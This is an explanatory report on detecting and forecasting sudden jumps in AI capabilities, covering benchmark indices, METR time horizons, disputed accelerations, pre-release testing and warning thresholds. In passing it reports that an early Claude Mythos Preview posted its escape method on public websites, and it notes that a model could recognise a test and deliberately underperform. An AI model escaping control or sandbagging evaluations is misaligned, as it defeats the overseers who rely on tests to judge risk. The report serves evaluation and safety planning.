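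Nobody knows whether the result would hold for frontier systems. Howe says that it covers one skill with a known precursor in small models, and does not show that the method works at the frontier. Published checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo models generally show the same order of events, but they can't test forecasts for individual runs. No precursor is known for most dangerous abilities, and a company that trains one enormous model can't compare it with 30 others.

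*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which analyses how a single attention head learns to copy, also gives a theoretical reason for doubt. With the standard form of attention, the theory predicts that the pattern appears all at once as the amount of training data grows, and that nothing measurable changes beforehand. This may not contradict Howe. The previous-token head can be an early sign of the induction head because the induction head depends on it, but there may be no early sign of the previous-token head itself. If so, skills built out of simpler parts will have precursors, but the simplest parts will always appear without warning.

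### How far ahead each method has worked

| Method | Longest demonstrated range | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then score | 1,000 times the computation | A skill that smaller models already show, and an unchanged recipe |
| Score on expert solutions | 18 times as far into training, for one model | Worked solutions |
| Public models | No single figure; covers skills that some models already have | Many models above chance |
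| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Training examples and checkpoints |
| Internal precursor | About the last 16% of the wait, in small models | A known precursor and many comparison runs |

Predictions extend furthest ahead for skills that models have already shown. For a skill that no model has yet shown, the evidence supports at most a warning from models trained with a few times less computation, and only when somebody has prepared for that particular skill.

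### Why a new training method breaks the forecast

All these methods assume that the future model will resemble the ones used to fit the curve. That assumption fails for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME mathematics competition rose more than fourfold after pretraining. A curve that predicts AIME scores from pretraining loss would give the same forecast before and after that rise, because the pretraining loss stayed the same. Chain-of-thought prompting causes the same problem, since it raised PaLM's scores without changing its loss.

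Repeated sampling might have done better, given the evidence from Yue, Chen and colleagues that base models can already solve such problems occasionally. A team that sampled a base model hundreds of times per problem could have seen that much of the ability was there, but could not have known when somebody would find a training method that brought it out reliably.

Alarm systems can fail in the same way. Howe had earlier studied 466 runs of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The overall size of the weights gave useful warning in ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training method so that this size no longer tracked learning, the median warning fell to zero. A more complicated alarm, which had been the best at avoiding false alarms in ordinary runs, also failed because it used the same signal to determine when not to sound.

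Forecasters can address this by refitting the curve whenever the training recipe changes, using a few small models trained the new way. Refitting takes time, and it can miss algorithms whose advantage appears only at large scale, as the transformer's did. In the first weeks after a change, forecasters should widen their ranges considerably, since the old curve may be wrong in either direction.

A harder problem is that all of these methods require someone to name the skill first, so that they can write the test, collect the worked solutions or find the precursor. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview posted details of its escape method on public websites, there were no scores for that behaviour from smaller models to extrapolate.

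Howe tried to get around this with a probe designed to detect any approaching change, without needing to identify the skill involved. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to be mostly detecting Howe's own changes to the training.

A developer can at least keep a list of tasks on which all its models still perform no better than chance. Wei and colleagues called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence. For each task, the developer can store a few expert solutions and test at every checkpoint whether the model is getting better at following them. The list will contain only skills that somebody has thought of, so it needs regular additions from horizon scanning.

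## Telling whether the pace of progress has changed

Forecasts from smaller models fail when developers change the training recipe, but analysts can still measure the models released afterwards to check whether progress has sped up. They place many models on one scale, plot them by release date and see whether later ones follow a steeper line. Since 2024 they have reported three accelerations: across the industry when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived in September 2024, at Anthropic from late 2025, and in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026.

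The 2024 acceleration is well established. The claims about Anthropic and OpenAI are newer, and people who accept the numbers disagree about what caused them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because the best models can go from near zero to near the maximum within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking many overlapping benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

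expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The table shows two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
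|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of ability, so the index needs many benchmarks to cover several years.

Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from all the known scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling reveal little about ability. Although the calculation uses no dates, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind the index, found that estimated capability rose linearly over time.

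### How METR measures time horizon

METR's time horizon relies on the same theory but takes the difficulty of each task from people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

1. Software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's value instead.
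2. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times on its own, and a program marks every attempt.
3. METR fits a curve to each system's results, ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t, where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, which works out as 2^(a/b) minutes.

If a is 4 and b is 0.8, the 50% time horizon is 2^5, or 32 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 10 minutes, so a system cannot reliably complete tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. The time horizon also does not measure how long the system itself takes.

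METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

### Why a unit on either scale has no fixed meaning

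Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If it had chosen 100 and 200, growth of 14 points a year would be 70. Epoch AI therefore warns in its *FAQ* that only a change in slope is informative, not the slope itself. Each update also re-estimates all the values, so a model's score can shift slightly even when its results have not changed.

Even the spacing between points depends on the formula. Equal steps in ECI multiply the odds of success by equal amounts, but they may not be equal in any other sense. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a straight trend into one that bends upwards. Smooth stretching could not create or remove a sharp corner, so a sudden break is more convincing evidence that the pace has changed than a gradual bend. However, the two are often hard to tell apart in noisy data from a few dozen models.

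The difficulty of a task doesn't rise evenly with its length. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's results without assuming that it does, and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the unevenness of the scale may account for some of the apparent acceleration in time horizons around 2024.

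The estimated pace also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but says they probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

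Errors in the human completion times distort the time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took these errors into account and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, while the time horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, a possibility that remains untested.

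### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful public test for an acceleration. It works like this:

1. Choose the metrics. Epoch AI used ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.
2. Prepare the data in four ways, such as keeping only models that set a record or only the main numbered releases. Two of the four use daily values, because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress.
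3. Fit eight curves. They include a straight line, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line with at most one bend. The other five steepen over time, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.
4. Fit each curve to the early data only, then measure how far its predictions are from the later results. For ECI, the first fit used models up to June 2024. Add the next observation and repeat.
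5. Compare the typical errors over the following six months, a period that Epoch AI chose in advance.
6. Check how firm the ranking is by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days. Any curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns also counts as one of the best.

It is important to test a fitted curve on later data because a flexible curve can match almost any past data. Suppose a score measured every six months goes 100, 103, 106, 113, 120. A straight line fitted to these five points predicts 123.4 for the next score, a quadratic curve predicts 129.4, and a line that bends at the third point predicts 127. If the next score is 127, the straight line's prediction is 3.6 points too low and the quadratic's is 2.4 too high, even though the quadratic fits the first five scores fairly well.

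ECI, time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across these three metrics, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others, so the 2024 change was both a jump and an acceleration. Several steepening curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the test cannot give a precise growth rate.

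The WeirdML index showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

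The agreement of three metrics out of four is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the three overlap. They measure many of the same models and mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers aimed reinforcement learning at these skills, and Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The best-performing curve also relies partly on hindsight, because an analyst in mid-2024 would not have known to separate reasoning models from the rest.

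The new pace then held steady, with no second acceleration in the record scores up to June 2026. According to Epoch AI's later figures, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The highest score rose from 136.6 to 150.0 in the eleven months to August 2025 and to 162.5 in the following ten months, a rate of about 15 points a year in both periods.

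### How long an acceleration stays hidden

Suppose growth in ECI rises from 8 to 15 points a year, roughly as it did in 2024. After six months, the best model is (15 − 8) × 0.5 = 3.5 points above the old trend. The 90% interval for a single leading model is about 3 points either way. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A single model released six months after growth sped up would therefore be only just distinguishable from a model on the old trend whose score was too high because of measurement error.

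The time until the gap equals the uncertainty of one score is

delay = uncertainty / (new rate − old rate)

| Old rate (points a year) | New rate | Months until the gap reaches 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 8 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 20 | 7 |
| 15 | 30 | 2.4 |

Several models give better evidence than one. If a new record comes every two months, an analyst has four scores after six months and seven after twelve, counting one at the start. The uncertainty of a slope fitted to these scores is the uncertainty of one score divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², where t is each model's date in years and t̄ is the average date. That is about 8 points per year after six months and 3.4 after twelve. If the measured new rate were 15 points per year, the range would be 7 to 23 after six months, which still includes the old rate of 8, and 12 to 18 after twelve months, which excludes it.

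By then the best model would have gained 15 points, which would have taken nearly two years at the old pace. The real delay is probably longer, because this calculation assumes that the analyst knows when the break happened and that score errors are independent. Epoch AI's comparison of curves appeared 19 months after the first reasoning models, although people had suspected an acceleration well before that.

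Companies can detect a change sooner because they can test models before releasing them. Outsiders usually have to wait for the release, and sometimes for enough benchmark results to place the model on the scale.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

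METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. Since October 2025, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

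Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the acceleration does not come from faster growth in training computation. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is hard to know whether other analysts would find the case stronger or weaker if they saw all of it.

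#### A jump, an acceleration, or both

The public results alone also fit a simpler explanation, in which progress jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. Including the recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

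The internal models do not rule out a mixture of a one-off jump and faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted the data well. The distinction matters to forecasters because only the faster growth will keep widening the gap from the old trend.

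#### Did Anthropic gain from reasoning training later?

Another LessWrong writer, replying to METR's report in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI's help with research was the cause. The writer attributes the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, which held most of the records at the time. Anthropic showed no acceleration that year but roughly doubled its pace in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up about twofold once, and Anthropic's speedup may simply have come when it began large-scale reasoning training.

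Epoch AI's scores broadly support this description. The rates in the table come from joining the first and last scores in each period.

| Company | Period | ECI at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to May 2024 | 126.2 → 128.8 | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 → 150.0 | 15 |
| OpenAI | August 2025 to April 2026 | 150.0 → 161.7 | 17 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 126.5 → 146.9 | 13 |
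| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 146.9 → 162.5 | 22 |

Anthropic's pace rose in late 2025, while OpenAI's barely changed. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI's pace should have risen similarly, since its staff also had strong coding models. But these rates are rough. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and excluding Claude Fable 5 lowers Anthropic's later rate from 22 points a year to 16.

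The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before the company's pace changed. The gain would have to come from a later expansion of reasoning training. That is possible, since OpenAI kept expanding its reasoning training after o1, but outsiders have no figures for how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did or when.

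METR's own view is compatible with this explanation, at least for late 2025. The two explanations differ more in what they predict for 2027. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new rate. If AI is speeding up the research, and better AI speeds it up further, the rate should keep rising, and other companies should follow.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

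On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to support a proposal for shared limits. OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Because loss is a negative logarithm, this means that growth in the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 2% a year to about 17% a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's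 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

Under the scaling law L = E + a/C^b, loss falls by slightly less each year if computation grows by the same factor every year. If loss fell faster instead, something must have changed, such as how fast computation grew, how good the algorithms were or how OpenAI measured the loss.

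#### Doubts about the measurement

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists several objections. OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

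A new tokenizer can change the average loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.40 on a file of 250 tokens, for a total of 100. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 220 longer tokens and the total stays at 100, the average rises by 0.05 to 0.45, enough to cancel more than two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change could have made the early part of the curve look too flat, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

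The choice of models also affects the early trend. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did fourteen months later. OpenAI could therefore already reach a lower loss in early 2025 with a bigger model, but chose not to build its next few models that way. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of date, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

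#### Delayed research arriving together

The main rival explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong writer points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together and then used computing power that it couldn't use before. The writer doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

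The loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, at a rate of 0.156 a year, after falling by 0.04 in the two years before the break. Spread evenly over the two and three-quarter years, the total fall is about 0.06 a year, a little under three times the old rate instead of seven times. On this rough calculation, catching up could account for much of the break but probably not all of it, unless the flat early period was itself partly an artefact.

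If OpenAI was only catching up on a backlog of old research, the break is closer to a jump than to an acceleration, and loss should soon fall more slowly. If the rate stays near 0.156 through 2027, the backlog will be a poor explanation for the break.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is some evidence for the catching-up account, but the two companies measured loss on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

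### Why other indices show no break in 2026

Neither ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index, changed trend when OpenAI's models may have suddenly got better at prediction, though one might expect ECI to speed up with such an improvement. In 2024, by contrast, ECI sped up while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, which explains both the 2024 mismatch and the one with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

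For 2026, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Models can use output tokens flexibly in the tests behind ECI and METR's index, so both measures reflect both abilities, while pretraining loss reflects only prediction. The researchers think the balance between these two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models.

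In an invented example, a company's models gain 15 points on the index in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 14 of those points come from using tokens better and 1 from better prediction. In 2026, 8 come from using tokens better and 7 from better prediction, so loss falls sharply that year even though the index rises no faster than in 2025.

A weakness of this explanation is that it requires a coincidence in which the gains from using tokens better slow down just as the gains from prediction speed up. That could happen if a company moved researchers and computing power from token use to prediction, but nobody has published evidence that OpenAI did. METR calls this a possible explanation, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

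It is also possible that ECI growth did speed up but nobody can see it yet. If growth rose from 15 to 20 points a year in February, ECI would be only 3.75 points above the old trend after nine months, barely more than the uncertainty of a single score. Fewer tests are also hard enough for the best models. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warned that measurement is becoming harder. The lack of a visible break in the indices is therefore only weak evidence that growth has not sped up.

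### A checklist for a claimed break

1. **How many models are there on each side of the break?** METR's early evidence of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, though later models bore it out. OpenAI's loss data include 13 models in all, so the later slope depends on a handful. Remove each model in turn and fit the lines again. If the break disappears without one particular model, that model may have been a one-off jump.

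2. **How did the analyst choose the date?** Suppose an analyst tries ten possible dates and accepts any break that noise would produce only 5% of the time. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false break would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. A date that comes from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning models, is more convincing than one chosen because it gives the best fit.

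3. **Are the tests close to their ceiling?** On ARC-AGI, a model 20 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5%. Another 5 points of capability would raise that only to 99.5%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Replacing old tests with harder ones solves this problem but can bend the trend, as METR's new tasks did. To separate the two effects, score the older models on the new tests as well.

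4. **Do the release dates reflect when the models were ready?** At 15 points a year, bringing a release forward by two months puts a model 2.5 points above the trend. Holding one back has the opposite effect, and Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview for more than a month before the public heard of it. Where possible, repeat the analysis using the dates when training finished.

5. **Does an independent measure change at about the same time?** Two indices that share benchmarks will also share their faults, so the second measure should use different evidence. The rise in disclosed software flaws in 2026 is a good example, although it covers only one kind of skill and partly reflects greater effort to find them. Disagreement between measures is not always a reason to dismiss a break. Anyone who had waited for OpenAI's loss to confirm the acceleration of 2024 would have missed it.

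## Testing models and setting warning thresholds before a jump

Trend lines show a change in the pace of AI progress only months after it begins, and outsiders usually can't add a model to them until it is released. Developers can detect a change sooner because they can test a model during training. They can also decide in advance which results would make them stop or add safeguards.

Most safety tests start from a list of known concerns. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that developers specify in advance which capabilities concern them. To find abilities not on the list, developers can run broad test suites, let experts explore the model, and use other models to generate tasks for it.

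### Broad test suites during training

A broad suite can reveal an unexpected ability only if somebody has written down what to expect. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Before training starts, choose the points at which to test, such as each doubling of the computation used so far. Predict the score on every benchmark at each point, with a 95% range.
2. At each point, briefly train a copy of the checkpoint to follow instructions, since a raw base model often fails to answer in the required form.
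3. Run the whole suite on the copy and flag every score outside its range.
4. Repeat the flagged tests with new questions, and read what the model wrote.
5. If a gain is real, test related skills that the suite leaves out.

The repeat tests are necessary because large suites produce many false alarms. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. If each score had a 95% forecast range, about 11 of the 212 would fall outside their ranges by chance. If lucky or unlucky questions caused all of these misses, repeating the tests would leave about one false alarm in every two rounds. Repeating the tests would not remove misses caused by a poor forecast.

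A test suite can't detect an ability that none of its tests requires, and it stops being useful when scores approach the maximum. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR gives no precise time horizons above that length. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach this range. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were also saturated. A checkpoint may also do worse than the finished model, which will have had more reinforcement learning and better tools.

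Testing skills separately can also miss what a model makes possible when someone combines them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more realistic test, the threat simulation, which covers a large part of a dangerous project from start to finish. For a biological attack, beginners might work through simulated versions of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and evaluators would compare how often each group succeeds. Such simulations are slow and expensive, and they cover only dangers that somebody has already imagined.

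### Letting experts explore a model

Unlike a fixed test, experts can follow up on anything odd they notice. For example, a chemist may recognize that a model's unusual route to a compound would work, even though an automatic grader would mark it wrong.

Experts often have little time to assess a model. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access to the model, including its reasoning. It relied mainly on the 212 scores, a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee and what it knew about earlier models. It added a few tests, including an open-ended research task that ended in a written report and a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR called the assessment preliminary.

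A small team is most likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 5,000, testers who run 500 sessions have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. They would need about 15,000 sessions for a 95% chance, and users of a popular product run more than that within hours of its release.

A developer can also survey its own staff, who spend far longer with a new model than outside testers. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

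### Models that invent tasks for other models

Automated Capability Discovery replaces the human explorer with a model. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that invents the tasks the scientist and the model that attempts them the subject. One model can play both parts. The method repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
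2. It writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It checks its own work for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

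Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both designed tasks and attempted them. This produced 1,330 new task families, in areas from logic puzzles to legal interpretation, at a cost of about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. But when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it didn't make the last change.

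The search was still producing new ideas when it ended, with about 20% of new proposals counted as novel. In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of passed answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that were passed, and a perfect score is 1.

Agreement was worse on tasks people found very difficult, and the judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. Both faults matter for detecting a jump, because a sudden new ability would probably first appear as success on a very hard task. One published success looks doubtful. The task was to identify an object's shape from three views, but on a literal reading the object is 7 units tall from the front and 5 from the side. GPT-4o described a pyramid without mentioning the inconsistency.

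The method can find an ability only if the scientist can come up with a task for it. The tasks were short exercises that GPT-4o answered by reasoning in text, so they would not have shown what an agent does over several hours on a networked computer. There was the same gap in Anthropic's automated tests of the early version of Mythos Preview that posted its escape method online.

The most useful variation for spotting jumps is probably to test successive models on the same archive of tasks. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o's tasks unchanged to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, to compare the two. A developer could do this with its previous and new models and look first at tasks where the old one always failed and the new one always succeeds. The new model should also generate its own tasks, because an older one may not generate any that are hard enough.

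### How much a better setup adds

A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do. The elicitation gap is how much the result would rise with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured such improvements in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. Matching the gain in score from most of the techniques they examined would have taken more than 5 times as much training computation, and for some it would have taken more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

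The gap between basic and optimised setups is still large. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast that by the start of 2026, agents with basic setups would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and agents with carefully optimised setups would score 87%. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games multiplied its odds by four. The next record-breaking model multiplied the odds on the official games by about five. Changing the settings therefore helped almost as much as a new leading model, although the two comparisons used different games.

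To estimate the remaining gap, a team can record how the score rises with the effort it spends on the setup. Suppose the score is 40% after one week of work, 52% after two, 58% after four and 61% after eight. Each doubling of effort adds half as much as the one before. If that continues, further doublings will add 1.5 points, then 0.75 and so on, for a total of 3 points, so the score will level off at about 64%. If the gains were not shrinking, the team would have no basis for estimating an upper limit.

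This estimate covers only the kinds of improvement that the team tried. It would not have predicted chain-of-thought prompting, for example. A model could also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make the curve level off too early. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers can help, because the training directly rewards success. The developer also has to consider how long people will keep using the model. If anyone can download the weights, outsiders can keep improving the setup for years.

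### Setting a threshold with a margin

A warning threshold has to be low enough that the developer can respond before the model reaches the level of concern. If the measured ability doubles every d months and the response takes T months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. To cover a jump worth J months of progress as well, the threshold must be lower than the level of concern by a factor of:

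margin = 2^((T + J)/d)

Suppose a developer tests every two months, takes one month to run and analyse the tests, and needs two more to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model passes the threshold the day after a test, so T is five months. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 131 days, or 4.3 months. A cautious developer might assume 3.5 months, given signs of acceleration since then.

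| Doubling time | Margin for a five-month response | Margin if a six-month jump also occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 3.5 months | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 12.7 |

If the level of concern is a time horizon of 160 hours (about a month of human work) and the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, the warning threshold is about 60 hours. Allowing for the jump lowers it to 18 hours. The formula treats the jump as extra months of ordinary growth, so it works for any measure that grows by a steady percentage.

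The developer could add more margin for the elicitation gap and for measurement error. If a better setup could double the time horizon, the threshold falls from 18 hours to 9. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the best estimate, and allowing for an error of that size lowers the threshold further, to 4 hours. Opus 4.5 had already passed that level in November 2025, with an estimated time horizon of 5.3 hours. Multiplying every worst case together therefore gives a threshold that a model passed a year ago, and people will ignore the warning.

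Shortening the response is usually better. A developer that prepares the safeguards beforehand and tests its models monthly instead of every two months could cut the five months to two. The margin that includes a jump then falls from 8.8 to 4.9, and the threshold rises from 18 hours to 33. Safeguards can also fail. The post on Anthropic's August report mentions that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

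The threshold also has to be within the range the test can measure. METR's tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so a developer that relied on them couldn't tell whether a model had passed 33 hours or 60. It could set the threshold at 16 hours, a tenth of the 160-hour level of concern, which would have allowed for the six-month jump. Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in spring 2026. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the warning would have come nearly a year before models reached 160 hours.

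### What company policies and the EU's Code ask for

The first company policies stated exact test intervals. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a new test at least every three months, or sooner if effective compute (a measure that combines computation and better algorithms) had grown fourfold. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a test after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

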